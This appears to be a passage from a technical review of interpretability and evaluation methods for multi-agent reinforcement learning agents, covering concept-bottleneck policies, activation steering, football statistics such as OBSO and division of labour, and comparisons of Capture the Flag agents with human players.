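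Bush and colleagues then tracked the decoded map while the agent computed. DRC runs its recurrent layers several times for each move, and when it had extra time before moving, the map matched its later actions more closely. Finally, in levels with a short route and a long one, they changed the plan by adding the probes' directions to the activations for particular squares. The map then showed the long route, and they could steer the agent along it.

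This goes further than the driving study because it measures where the agent went rather than what another probe decoded. It also partly avoids confusing the agent's present position with its future one. A mark on a square several steps away gives little information about where the agent is now, so if the mark changes the route, it probably does so as part of a plan.

A plan is relatively easy to find in Sokoban, however, because only the agent and the boxes it pushes move, and each square of the grid corresponds to a known location in the network. The LSTMs of the football and Capture the Flag agents have no unit assigned to each place on the pitch or map. A plan to pass would also have to include what a teammate and two opponents will do in the meantime, and those players would react to any change a researcher made.

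### Agents that must act through named concepts

Interventions are easier on agents like Grupen's, whose decisions pass through a layer of named concepts. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, call this design a concept bottleneck policy. One part of the network estimates the concepts from an observation, and the other part chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training minimises

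L = L_RL + λ · L_C

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_C measures the errors in the concept estimates, and λ sets how much those errors count. The simulator supplies the correct values during training.

Overwriting an agent's estimate directly tests whether the team's reward depends on it. The test for coordination replaces everything an agent estimates about its teammate, in the simplest case with zeros, and measures the drop in the team's reward. If the reward does not drop, the agent was not using information about its teammate. The test for laziness replaces the agent's estimates about itself, which incapacitates it. If the reward still does not drop, the agent was contributing nothing. Grupen and colleagues report that the tests reliably identified teams that had learned to coordinate even where the task did not require it.

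In his thesis, Grupen reports that both agents in a cooperative task depended heavily on their teammate's orientation. In a version of Capture the Flag, one red player did worse only when he overwrote its estimates of the opposing attacker and of its own flag, so he identified it as a defender. The other red player's behaviour depended on both opponents and both flags, so he identified it as the attacker. He therefore assigned the roles based on the information each player uses, which is better evidence of its role than where it tends to stand.

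Replacing an input with zero can make these tests misleading, because zero is often a meaningful value. If the input is a teammate's position, the agent may act as if the teammate were at the centre of the map and move to avoid it. The team then does worse because of false information rather than missing information. Grupen discusses the related problem that a replacement value may be unlike anything the policy was trained on.

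A team can also coordinate without passing either test. Agents with fixed habits that suit each other, like those in Tessera and colleagues' guessing game, perform just as well without their estimates of each other. The test would classify them as independent, correctly in the sense that neither responds to the other. A useful player may also look lazy if its teammate takes over its work as soon as it stops.

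Grupen tries to find dependencies between agents by linking interventions that have similar outcomes. He illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose one of two levers, and if both choose correctly, agent 1 then chooses between two doors. Agent 1 earns 1 for the correct lever and 1 for the correct door. If an intervention makes agent 1's estimate of the correct door useless, agent 1 guesses and earns 1.5 on average. If an intervention makes agent 2's estimate of the correct lever useless, the game ends early half the time, and agent 1 again earns 1.5 on average. Grupen links the two interventions because their outcomes match, and the link correctly suggests that agent 1 depends on agent 2.

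The link depends on the numbers, though. With four doors instead of two, agent 1 averages 1.25 when it guesses the door but still gets 1.5 when agent 2 guesses. The outcomes no longer match, although agent 1 depends on agent 2 as much as before.

### What correcting a concept can reveal

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tried concept policies in a game of tag, in simulation and on small wheeled robots. Attackers try to reach a goal, and defenders try to tag them first. Only the defenders learned. The attackers followed one of three scripts: sweep left, sweep right or move at random. The defenders had to estimate five concepts, including the attackers' script (Strategy) and the angle and distance to each attacker (Orientation and Position).

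When the researchers forced Strategy to "left" or "right" in simulated three-against-three games, the defending team moved to that side. Forcing the concept for "an opponent is within range" made defenders much more likely to attempt a tag. Forcing both defenders to pursue the same target lowered their win rate. These effects match the concepts' names. The architecture ensures that actions depend on the concept layer, but it does not guarantee that the policy responds sensibly to each entry.

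The researchers also had a program correct the defenders' mistaken estimates during play, and trained new policies on smaller sets of concepts. The table gives win rates for two against two:

| Concepts included | Trained on these only, simulation | These corrected, simulation | These corrected, robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| All except Orientation and Position | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
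| All except Strategy | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Orientation and Position only | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Orientation and Position matter, even though the defenders won 84% of games in simulation whether or not the program corrected them. A policy trained without these concepts won only 23% of its games, and on the robots, leaving them uncorrected reduced the win rate from 95% to 20%. The corrections made no difference in simulation because the estimates there were already nearly right, and an intervention without an effect is informative only if it changed something by a meaningful amount.

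Strategy shows the opposite pattern. Forcing it moves the whole team, yet a policy trained without it won 80% of games, compared with 83% for one trained on everything. This is presumably because a defender can infer from the attackers' positions which side they have chosen. A large effect from steering therefore does not measure how much an agent needs the information.

The robot results come from only 20 games per policy, so the smaller differences in that column are unreliable. For example, correcting only Orientation and Position gave a win rate of 80%, but also correcting the range and target concepts oddly lowered it to 60%. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute part of this drop to those extra corrections making the policy's own estimate of Strategy worse.

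### Information that goes round the concepts

Five concepts cannot cover everything a defender might need, so the researchers also trained "soft" policies with a second, unlabelled channel. In two-against-two games, the soft policy had nine numbers for the range, strategy and target concepts and 23 unlabelled ones. It won 51% of its games on average, although this varied a lot between training runs. A policy with the same concepts but no unlabelled channel won 23%. The extra numbers evidently carried some of the information that Orientation and Position would have supplied.

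This weakens any explanation that mentions only the concepts. On the robots, the soft policy's win rate fell from 10% to zero when its concepts were corrected. The errors that mattered were probably in the unlabelled channel, where nobody could identify or correct them.

Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep the two channels separate by removing correlations between them during training, a step called whitening. They found that training was more stable when they removed the correlations only partly. Removing them completely would still leave other kinds of dependence. For example, if a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and an unlabelled number holds its square, the two are uncorrelated, but the unlabelled number is 0 exactly when the concept is 0.

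Even in a policy with no second channel, concept values can carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose a policy estimates the probability that its teammate is unmarked. A person would read both 0.91 and 0.93 as yes, but the network could learn to use 0.91 when the ball is on the left and 0.93 when it is on the right. The estimate would look accurate while also encoding the ball's position. Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 before the policy uses it would expose this, because play would get worse even though each concept still meant the same thing.

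### Analysing trained networks or building readable ones

Poupart and colleagues argue for analysing ordinary networks partly on practical grounds. Patching, steering and the search for interpretable features need no change to the architecture, so researchers can apply them to large systems after training or to an agent as it trains. They acknowledge that these methods can produce convincing but false explanations, that their metrics often predict little, and that it is hard to separate causes from correlations. Because there is also no correct explanation to compare results with, they want standard evaluations that include unfamiliar situations.

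The concept studies challenge the view that making a policy readable lowers its performance. Grupen and colleagues report no loss, and in the tag game the hard concept policy won 83% of simulated games, compared with 19% for an ordinary network. But the ordinary network was a weak competitor that had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever its opponents did. The concept policies also received labels that it did not. On the robots, before any corrections, the ordinary network did better than the concept policies, with 35% against their 25% and 10%.

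The fall to 23% without two of the concepts supports Poupart and colleagues' position, because it shows how much depends on the designer's list of concepts. A designer can write a sufficient list for tag in an afternoon, but nobody has one for keeping a body with 56 joints upright while dribbling past a defender.

The choice also depends on the goal. Researchers who want to know what agents come to represent when they learn only from reward have to analyse ordinary networks, since a concept policy represents a teammate's position partly because its training required it. For a team of robots that people must supervise and correct, the 95% win rate with corrections is a good reason to build the concepts in, provided the designers also check what information bypasses them.

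### Letting the game run on

Researchers can do most of these interventions on a recording. They replay a match, change the agent's hidden state at one step and look at the new action probabilities, while the rest of the recorded match plays out unchanged. They call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the agent carries out its new action and the other players respond.

The difference is large in team play. If removing a direction makes the footballer dribble when it would have passed, a defender moves towards the ball, the teammate stops its run, and the next observation comes from a situation that isn't in the recording. Small effects can build up. An intervention that changes the player's action on only 2% of steps will change at least one action in 87% of 100-step stretches. Effects can also vanish, for instance if the teammate comes back to collect the ball and the team scores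 anyway. An open-loop test would miss both the build-up and the recovery.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran both kinds of test on pairs of small language models. Each pair played ten-round games in which both players chose A or B every round, and in some games they exchanged short, non-binding messages before each choice. Players switched between A and B from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

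For the open-loop test, the researchers kept the history of a game with messages fixed and altered only the latest message. If p is the model's probability of choosing A in one round and q its probability in the next, the expected rate of switching is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, for example, it is 0.26. By this measure, the partner's latest message reduced switching by about 13 percentage points in the model Qwen and had practically no effect in Granite. In full games, however, messages had reduced switching by 83 points in Qwen and 74 in Granite. The two measurements isolate slightly different effects, because deleting the latest message leaves the effects of earlier ones in the history. Lorè and colleagues suggest that Granite's stability may come from this accumulated interaction, which a test of single decisions cannot measure.

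They then intervened on a model's activations while it played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by choosing B, but both earn more if both choose A than if both choose B. They averaged the model's activations separately after messages that stressed mutual benefit and after messages that stressed self-interest, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Each average gave equal weight to cases where the partner had last played A and cases where it had last played B, so that the direction would not simply encode the partner's last move. They removed the direction every time the model chose an action, using the same formula as in the passing example, but did not intervene when it wrote messages.

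In Qwen, removing it at layer 22 of 28 raised switching from 6% to 70%. In the model Falcon, removing it at layer 20 raised switching by 58 percentage points. Removals up to layer 18 had no significant effect in either model. After the removal, Qwen's choices remained about as uncertain as those of a player who picks one action 97% of the time, so it was alternating with confidence rather than choosing at random.

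That is strong evidence that the course of the game depends on something along this direction, but it is less clear what. The two kinds of message recommend different actions as well as expressing different attitudes, so the direction could represent either "choose A" or mutual benefit. The researchers used random directions as a control when they added to the activations but, as they acknowledge, not in the closed-loop removal. A random direction would be a weak control anyway, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it usually contains very little of the activation, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer comparison would remove other directions along which the activations vary just as much.

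A closed-loop result also combines the change in the player's own behavior with the other players' reactions to it. For the footballers, one could run the removal twice, once with a teammate that repeats its recorded movements and once with a teammate that responds. If the team loses possession only when the teammate responds, the teammate's reaction is part of the explanation.

### Explanations run as strategies

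One can test an explanation by following it instead of intervening on the network. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,000 games by trained agents in each of several tasks. In one task, based on StarCraft II, four tanks have to defeat an enemy force and reach a target. The method groups similar games, averages the actions within short intervals, keeps those that at least two tanks perform together and merges repetitions. This produces a short script: pull back, spread out, pull back again, advance, then concentrate fire on enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in that order.

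The researchers then had the tanks follow the script. The tanks won 93.2% of games, compared with 93.7% under the original policy. The researchers summarise this as 93% of the original performance, but it is more than 99%. Changing one of the spreading moves reduced the win rate to 88.1%, and removing the spreading altogether reduced it to 19.8%, so the script evidently includes something essential to winning this battle.

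A script with no hidden state and no observations cannot represent where the enemies are, yet it wins as often as a network that may represent this in detail. The win rate is therefore almost no evidence of what the network represents. The script can win this often because the scenario varies little from game to game, as the researchers note in their description of the task. Changing where the enemies start would probably distinguish a policy that tracks them from the script, since only the policy could adjust.

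The study also asked 31 participants to watch games with and without the explanations and rate them. Median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. Such ratings measure whether people like an explanation, and the experts who rated hypotheses about the Diplomacy agent preferred the ones that helped least. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) used a harder test, which asked people questions about a team's behaviour. Their method turns recordings of the team into diagrams of which tasks must precede which, and into answers such as "task A must be completed first, and task B may need to be". People who received these explanations answered significantly more questions correctly. Because the method never examines the inside of a network, this result also concerns only people's understanding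 of the team's behaviour.

Even a script that matched an agent's behaviour perfectly would not show what the agent represents. Suppose one footballer passes when its teammate is unmarked, and another passes when the nearest defender is facing away. If these two conditions always occur together in the recorded matches, the footballers will make identical passes, and one script will describe both. Only an intervention that changes one condition but not the other, on the pitch or in the hidden state, could tell them apart.

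## Measuring learned team play with human football statistics

Comparisons between learned players and real footballers have to rely on their behaviour on the pitch, because researchers cannot fit linear probes to human players during a match. Liu and colleagues used a set of statistics to track how their humanoid players' behaviour changed during training. They defined most of these statistics themselves, but took one, off-ball scoring opportunity (OBSO), from the analysis of professional football.

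### Measuring what training did not reward

One of the statistics, territory, is the share of points on the pitch whose closest player belongs to the team. One scheme in the ablation study also rewarded players for territory, so a high value under that scheme would show only that the training worked. If players spread out without that reward, doing so presumably helped them with something else, such as winning. On most statistics, the players trained without the reward came out about the same as those trained with it.

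An unrewarded statistic can still be closely tied to the rewards. The reward for running towards the ball went only to the closest player on each team, so a teammate gained nothing from joining the chase. The reward for sending the ball towards goal favours long kicks upfield, and if a teammate happens to reach such a kick first, it counts as a long pass. Better teamwork statistics are therefore weaker evidence of learned teamwork than they would be if goals had been the only reward. The players trained on goals alone in the ablation study played too poorly to show whether these statistics would improve without the other rewards.

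Judging whether the players resemble a human team also requires human values on the same scale, because a statistic that rises throughout training may be approaching the human level or may have passed it long ago. Even teams with equal values may play differently. Two teams can complete the same share of long passes while one builds attacks patiently and the other kicks the ball forward without a clear target.

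### Division of labour and passing

Division of labour measures how far teammates avoid crowding the ball:

division of labour = 1 − (share of steps with both players near the ball) / (share of steps with at least one player near it)

The formula in the study's appendix gives the proportion of steps with at least one player near the ball on which only one player is near it. "Near" means within 2 metres. If at least one player is near the ball on 60% of steps and both are near it on 9%, the result is 1 − 0.09/0.60, or 0.85. The table in the main text instead describes the statistic as the proportion of all steps on which exactly one player is near the ball, which would give the same team 0.51. The appendix formula fits the study's explanation of the values better.

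It helps to know what two players would score if they ignored each other. Suppose each is near the ball with probability p, independently of the other. Then

division of labour = 1 − p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.1 this is about 0.95, and for p = 0.5 it is about 0.67. Two beginners who rarely reach the ball therefore look very well organised, and their score falls as they learn to run.

A pass is any pair of consecutive touches by two teammates without a goal in between, so an accidental deflection can count. Pass frequency is the proportion of all touches that are passes of at least 5 metres, and pass range is the proportion of passes that travel at least 10 metres. These distances don't carry over directly to real football because the humanoids are 1.5 metres tall and play on pitches of 400 to 1,400 square metres. If the smallest pitch is 1.5 times as long as it is wide, 10 metres is about two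 fifths of its length, but less than a tenth of the length of a full-size pitch.

### From ball-chasing to coordination

Liu and colleagues divide training into two phases. The first lasted about 1.5 billion steps, or roughly 24 hours, about 2% of the whole run. The players learned to get up, and their speed and possession improved rapidly. But division of labour fell as both teammates crowded around the ball, and they spent less time at least 5 metres apart. At the end of this phase, fewer than 20% of passes travelled more than 10 metres.

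In the second phase, division of labour recovered and eventually exceeded 0.85. One player usually went for the ball while the other often moved upfield. By the end of training, 6% of touches were passes, and about 40% of passes travelled more than 10 metres. The change was gradual, and the number of long passes was still growing after two weeks. The players also got better at intercepting the ball.

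The players became more mobile, which could explain the early fall in division of labour without any increase in selfishness, because two mobile players who both want the ball will meet at it. The later rise is better evidence of teamwork, because crowding decreased while the share of time with at least one player near the ball stayed high. Suppose that share was 80%. Two players who ignored each other would then both be near the ball on about 31% of steps, giving a division of labour of 0.62. To reach 0.85, they would have to cut the 31% to 12%, which they could do only if one player's movements depended on where the other was.

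A rule as simple as "if my teammate is closer to the ball, run upfield" would produce much of that dependence, and whether the agent is the closest player can be decoded from its hidden state. A high division of labour therefore doesn't show that a player anticipates a pass, although the growing sensitivity to teammates and the results of the passing probe task are consistent with anticipation.

The increase in long passes may partly reflect weaker pressure from opponents rather than better cooperation. For each snapshot of an agent, the researchers recorded 100 episodes of 90 seconds against the same fixed set of evaluation agents, which is sensible for tracking progress. But after about two weeks of training, the best player decisively beat all of them, and a team that dominates its opponents has more time to look up and pass. Matches between equally strong teams at each stage would separate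 the two explanations, and would also be closer to conditions in a professional league.

The published error bars measure variation between episodes, based on 300 episodes played by the top three agents of one population. They do not measure variation between training runs, so they do not show how repeatable the two phases are, or whether another population would start to coordinate at the same point.

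### How OBSO values a position

Most football statistics concern the player with the ball. William Spearman introduced OBSO in *Beyond Expected Goals* (2018) to value the positions of attackers who don't have it. For every location r on the pitch, the model multiplies three probabilities and then adds up the products:

OBSO = Σ P(T_r) · P(C_r | T_r) · P(S_r | C_r, T_r)

T_r means that the next touch of the ball happens at r, C_r means that the attacker controls the ball there, and S_r means that a shot from there scores. All three depend on the current state of the match. Spearman calculated control for the whole attacking team, while Liu and colleagues calculated it for one receiving player.

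The model of where the ball goes is a bell-shaped distribution, adjusted towards places that the passing team controls. The model of control compares arrival times. Suppose a pass travels 15 metres at 10 metres per second, so it arrives after 1.5 seconds. A receiver 4 metres from the target takes half a second to react, then runs at 4 metres per second, and also arrives after 1.5 seconds. A defender 7 metres away with the same reaction time and speed needs 2.25 seconds. The receiver will probably get the ball, and the model converts such differences in arrival time into a probability. The scoring model is a curve that gives the chance of scoring at each distance from the goal.

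Now take a spot on the wing where the ball goes next with probability 0.02. If the receiver would control it there with probability 0.6 and score from there with probability 0.1, the spot contributes 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0012, or 0.12%. A real calculation repeats this for a fine grid of locations. Dividing the pitch into just four regions shows how the sum works:

| Region | Ball goes there | Receiver controls it | Shot scores | Product |
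|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of goal | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0045 |
| Receiver's wing | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0140 |
| Midfield | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| Own half | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The total is about 0.024, so the receiver has about a 2.4% chance of scoring with the next touch. The area in front of goal is the best place to shoot from but contributes less than the wing, because the ball is unlikely to get there and defenders would probably win it if it did. The lecture slides *A survey-lite of tracking-based soccer research* (2023) reproduce an example from Spearman's paper, which used 58 professional matches. The total in that example is 1.1% for a moment of real play.

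Liu and colleagues report two versions, both using the map at the moment the passer kicks the ball. *Total receiver OBSO* adds up the whole map, as in the table, so it includes promising places where the ball never went. *Receiver OBSO* takes only the value at the point where the receiver then gets the ball, so it also depends on whether the passer sends the ball to a valuable place.

The receiver value is harder to interpret than the total, because a single point on the map has no probability of its own. Spearman warns that the map gives a density, which becomes a probability only when summed over an area. If the receiver's wing were divided into 100 equal squares with the same conditions in each, every square would contribute 0.00014 instead of 0.014, although nothing on the pitch had changed. Receiver values calculated on the same grid can be compared with each other, but they can't be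 read as chances of a goal.

### A rising score for an unchanged position

Both versions of OBSO rose over training, although no reward used either. Liu and colleagues conclude that players learned to position themselves where they were more likely to score, and describe the result as quantifiable evidence that they understand the dynamics of the game. The increase is harder to interpret because the researchers refitted the model's parameters at each checkpoint, using that agent's own matches, so the measure changed along with the players. Spearman had used one set of parameters for all the players in his study.

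Suppose a receiver stands in exactly the same place early and late in training. The ball goes there with probability 0.02 and the receiver controls it with probability 0.6. Early on, a shot from that distance scores 5% of the time. Later the players shoot better and score 20% of the time:

early: 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0006
late: 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.0024

The value of the position has quadrupled without anyone moving.

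The other two parts of the model can drift in the same way. The control model uses the agent's own average running speed, and players who run faster control more of the pitch from the same starting point. The model of where the ball goes is fitted to the agent's own passes and other transfers between players, which become longer. If that distribution is a symmetrical bell curve around the ball, widening it from 5 to 10 metres makes its value 15 metres away about seven times as large. This matters a good deal because the main text defines the statistic only for passes of 15 metres or more.

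Refitting the model is reasonable because a spot 10 metres from goal is worth more to a team that can score from there, and parameters from the final agents would overrate the chances of a beginner who can barely kick. OBSO with refitted parameters estimates how good the team's opportunities are, given its current skill. But that estimate alone cannot show that the players stand in better places, which is what matters for teamwork.

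One could check this directly with the recorded matches by applying the final parameters to positions from every checkpoint and measuring how much of the rise remains. If the early positions scored 0.0020 under the final model and the late ones 0.0024, positioning would account for only a small part of the quadrupling in the example. Repeating the calculation with early parameters would show whether the result depends on the choice of model.

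### Which passes enter the average

OBSO is appealing largely because it can credit a player for a good run even if the ball never comes. Liu and colleagues, however, calculate it only for completed passes. If a player makes ten runs into dangerous positions and receives the ball twice, the other eight runs do not count. The average can also rise because passers get better at choosing when to pass, with no change in how the receivers run. Calculating the total at regular intervals, whether or not a pass follows, would measure the receivers' positioning more directly.

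The paper is also inconsistent about the minimum pass length. The main text defines receiver OBSO for passes of at least 15 metres, while the appendix describes both versions of OBSO for passes of at least 5 metres. With the 15-metre minimum, the early averages must come from few passes, since long ones were rare then. With the 5-metre minimum, a change in the mix of short and long passes can change the average. Suppose short passes have an average value of 1 and long ones 3, in arbitrary units. If the share of long passes rises from 20% to 40%, the overall average rises from 1.4 to 1.8 even though neither kind of pass has improved. The rise in OBSO may therefore partly reflect longer passes, which pass range already measures.

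*Evaluation of creating scoring opportunities for teammates in soccer via trajectory prediction* (2022) points out that OBSO's original scoring curve uses only distance, although the angle to the goal and the position of defenders may also matter. *Space evaluation at the starting point of soccer transitions* (2025) notes that OBSO generally gives low values to positions far from the goal. A humanoid that drops back to offer a teammate under pressure a safe pass would therefore get almost no credit.

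Still, the rise in OBSO is reasonable evidence that the teams created better chances. Division of labour is the stronger evidence of coordination, because its threshold stayed at 2 metres throughout and calculating it didn't require fitting a model.

We can't tell from either statistic how human the play is, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the agents' values with human ones. The 1.1% from Spearman's example is not a suitable human comparison. It describes one moment of an eleven-a-side match with a goalkeeper and uses a scoring curve for professionals, whereas the humanoid teams have two players each and no assigned roles.

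### Passing networks in simulated and real matches

Scott, Fujii and Onishi (2021), in *How does AI play football?*, compared learned play with real matches. They used Google Research Football, a video-game simulation of the full eleven-a-side game that does not model the physics of jointed bodies. They trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning against the game's built-in opponents, then ran 5,250 matches between 15 snapshots from different points in training to rate their strength.

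Comparing these agents with people requires statistics that don't depend on running speed or match length. The comparison uses the passing network, which records how often each player passes to each teammate. Two players count as close in this network if they pass to each other frequently. Closeness measures how short a player's connections to all teammates are. Betweenness measures how often a player lies on the shortest route between two others. PageRank roughly estimates how likely each player is to have the ball after many passes.

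The real data came from five matches in 2019 between three leading teams in Japan's J1 League. For each team and for the best and worst agents, the researchers repeatedly drew 500 passes at random and calculated six network statistics. On three of them (the average and spread of betweenness, and the spread of closeness), the worst agent was far from the real teams and the best agent was much closer. The other three (average closeness, and the spread and minimum of PageRank) showed no such improvement. On PageRank and closeness, even the worst agent overlapped with the real teams, so there was less room to improve.

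The results only partly support Scott and colleagues' conclusion that an agent can learn to play in a similar style to real footballers without explicit programming. They judged similarity by looking at plots. They also drew repeated samples of passes from the same few matches, which shows how much the choice of passes affects the results but not how much a team varies from week to week. In addition, the agents played one another, whereas the J1 teams played strong professional opponents.

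A more basic problem is that the agent controlled only the active player, switching between players during the match, while the game's built-in rules moved the rest of the team. Those rules send teammates forward with the ball, which affects who is available for a pass. If the resulting passing network resembles a real team's, the rules may be partly responsible. Running the same analysis with a scripted or random passer among the same teammates would show how much they contribute. The humanoid experiment doesn't have this problem because the learned policy controls every player.

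The description of the passing style is also doubtful. The spread of betweenness rose with playing strength (correlation 0.65), and Scott and colleagues interpret a large spread as a sign of balanced passing with little dependence on one player. A simple case suggests that a large spread instead indicates dependence on one player. If three players pass only to and from a fourth, the fourth lies on every route between the others, while they lie on none, so the spread is large. If all four pass to each other equally often, every route is direct and the spread is zero. The best agent may well resemble the J1 teams on this statistic, but the similarity could be that they rely on a few central players.

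The strongest correlation in the study, −0.91, was between an agent's rating and the lowest PageRank in its team. The researchers suspect that this lowest value belongs to the goalkeeper and that agents quickly learn to keep the ball away from their own goal. Stronger agents also took more shots (a correlation of 0.77) and tended to make fewer passes, though that correlation (−0.5) fell just short of statistical significance. Some habits that help agents win in this simulator evidently make their play more like a real team's, but others may not.

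### Recent work that starts from real matches

Research from 2025 and 2026 often trains models on recordings of real football instead of comparing simulated play with it. *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (2025) gives part of the reason, citing Scott and colleagues for a strategic gap between agents trained in simulation and real players. Scott and colleagues interpreted their results more optimistically, but the data are consistent with both readings because three of the six statistics support each.

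Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, used 95 J1 League matches to estimate the value of the actions open to all 22 players. A player without the ball can move in one of eight directions or stay put. A baseline that treats each player's values independently rated running forward as the best choice in 99.21% of the off-ball situations tested, which is implausible given that it learned from professional matches. The new method uses game theory to treat the players' decisions as interdependent, and the direction it most often rated best accounted for only 17.63% of situations.

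More varied advice is not necessarily better, since a method that picked among the nine options at random would choose each about 11% of the time and be even more varied. Ide and colleagues support their method with examples of sensible runs, and acknowledge that it handles defensive positioning less well. If further checks support the method, researchers could use it to score agents in Google Research Football, which also has 22 players, but it would not transfer easily to two-a-side humanoids.

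Few researchers have access to tracking data from professional matches, so *Simulating Tracking Data to Advance Sports Analytics Research* (2025) generates simulated data with Google Research Football and uses it to build analysis models. A passing model developed on such data will be useful to real teams only to the extent that the simulated players pass like real ones.

Other projects train agents to play in a desired style, so the statistics are no longer independent evidence. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) adjusts style parameters to change how a team plays, and instructions to attack produced more shots and goals than an instruction to play a balanced game. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) steers agents towards human common sense during training and then reports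 orderly formations and coherent passing. These results are useful for making games, but they can't show whether competition alone leads to human-like teamwork. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) relies on judgement instead of match statistics. An experienced player found that the trained goalkeeper moved much more realistically than the built-in one.

The missing human values for comparison with the humanoids would not be hard to collect. One could track four people playing two against two on a small pitch enclosed by boards, without goalkeepers or throw-ins, and calculate division of labour, pass frequency and pass range with the same formulas, scaling distances for the players' height. Both beginner and experienced pairs would be worth recording. If experienced pairs scored around 0.7 for division of labour, for example, the agents' 0.85 would mean that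 they stay out of each other's way more than good human players do.

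## Comparing agents with human players

Researchers comparing agents with people can ask who wins, whether both rely on the same abilities, whether they behave alike, or whether they can play well on the same team. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Chess programs beat every grandmaster by examining far more positions than a person could, so they win without sharing the grandmaster's abilities. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents that played the cooking game Overcooked very well with copies of themselves did much worse with human partners. Capture the Flag provides some evidence on all four questions because people and agents can play in the same match.

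### Who won at Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person video games and ran five tournaments of eight players. Each person played two practice games against scripted bots, then seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, some human and some artificial. The players didn't know which were human and could not communicate, and the mazes were new to everyone. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per five-minute game than a team of two FTW agents.

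Two professional games testers played under better conditions, as they could talk to each other and played for hours against the same two agents, whose weights were fixed. On one complex, fixed map, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had studied the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps and coordinated their runs to avoid them. When the researchers went back to generating a new map for every game, the testers found no strategy that worked reliably. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

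Those percentages would fit four wins and a draw in 16 games. If the testers played so few, their true win rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 52%. We can learn more about the agents from the result on the fixed map. They had habits that people could learn to predict, and unlike the testers, they could not change their habits between games. Who wins therefore depends partly on whether the people can study the map.

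### Reaction time and aim

The agents and the human players were good at different parts of the game:

| Measure | People | FTW agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an opponent appearing to an attempted tag | 559 ms | 258 ms |
| Time from an opponent appearing to a successful tag | 627 ms | 233 ms |
| Tagging accuracy | 48% | 80% |
| Share of tags made from more than 5 map units away | 17% | 0.5% |

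The agents were faster and more accurate, but people were much better at a distance, perhaps because they saw a sharper picture and could aim more finely. The reaction time measurement excluded opponents more than 1.5 map units away, so it covered only the range where the agents had the advantage. It is also imperfect because a player who already happens to be turning towards an opponent will seem to react quickly.

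To find out how much the agents' aim mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues made some of their tags fail at random. If 40% of the hits fail, for example, accuracy drops from 80% to 48%, the human level. Against scripted bots of medium skill, the agents won practically every game at their normal accuracy and about 90% of games at 40% accuracy. At human accuracy they still beat the bots more often than people did, so better aim cannot fully explain their advantage over people.

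However, the impaired agents' average lead in flags was about the same as the human players'. The two results are compatible, because a team that always wins by 10 flags has the same average lead as one that wins half its games by 22 and loses the other half by 2. The agents with reduced aim may therefore have been more consistent than a mixed group of people without being better on average.

The test also left most other differences between agents and people in place. The agents still reacted and turned as fast as before, and they still saw a coarser image than people did. Random failures spoil easy and difficult shots equally, while a person misses difficult ones more often. The opponents were bots, so the test doesn't show how impaired agents would do against people. The test was also biased against the agents because the researchers did not retrain them. Agents trained with shots that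 often failed might have learned to tag less and avoid opponents more.

In a similar test, the researchers blocked some of the agents' attempts to tag, so that a successful tag took longer on average. The win rate did not change at average times of up to 375 milliseconds, but it fell to 85% at 448 milliseconds. This method could not slow the agents to the human average of 627 milliseconds. It also delayed only the tag, so the agents could still see an opponent at once and start to dodge.

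Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, describe a better test, in which they trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. That is four of an agent's steps, and close to the reaction times reported for people who play video games. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents and intermediate players won 12%. Players who were specifically looking for weaknesses won 30%. (New Scientist reported the delay together with the 16-flag margin, but that margin had appeared in the preprint a year earlier, which describes agents that respond in 258 milliseconds.)

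The delayed agents made about as many tags as people did, and Jaderberg and colleagues conclude from this that the agents had no advantage in tagging. Equal counts do not establish this, since a player who hits with 20 of 25 attempts (80%) makes as many tags as one who hits with 20 of 42 (48%). The delayed agents also captured, picked up and recovered more flags than people did. This is more informative, because it suggests that they were better at getting around the map or at choosing when to go for a flag, though better-timed tags could have produced some of the extra flags.

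### Similar behaviour at different strengths

The recurring behaviours that Jaderberg and colleagues found by clustering two-second clips allow a comparison of style. For people and for several snapshots of the agent, they counted how much of a game each of the 32 behaviours took up. They then compared these profiles using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ · Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² )

Here p_i and q_i are the shares of behaviour i in the two profiles. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no behaviours in common. Suppose there were only two behaviours, and people spent 30% of their time defending and 70% attacking. An agent that spent 40% of its time defending would be at a distance of 0.07 from people, and one that spent 70% defending would be at 0.29.

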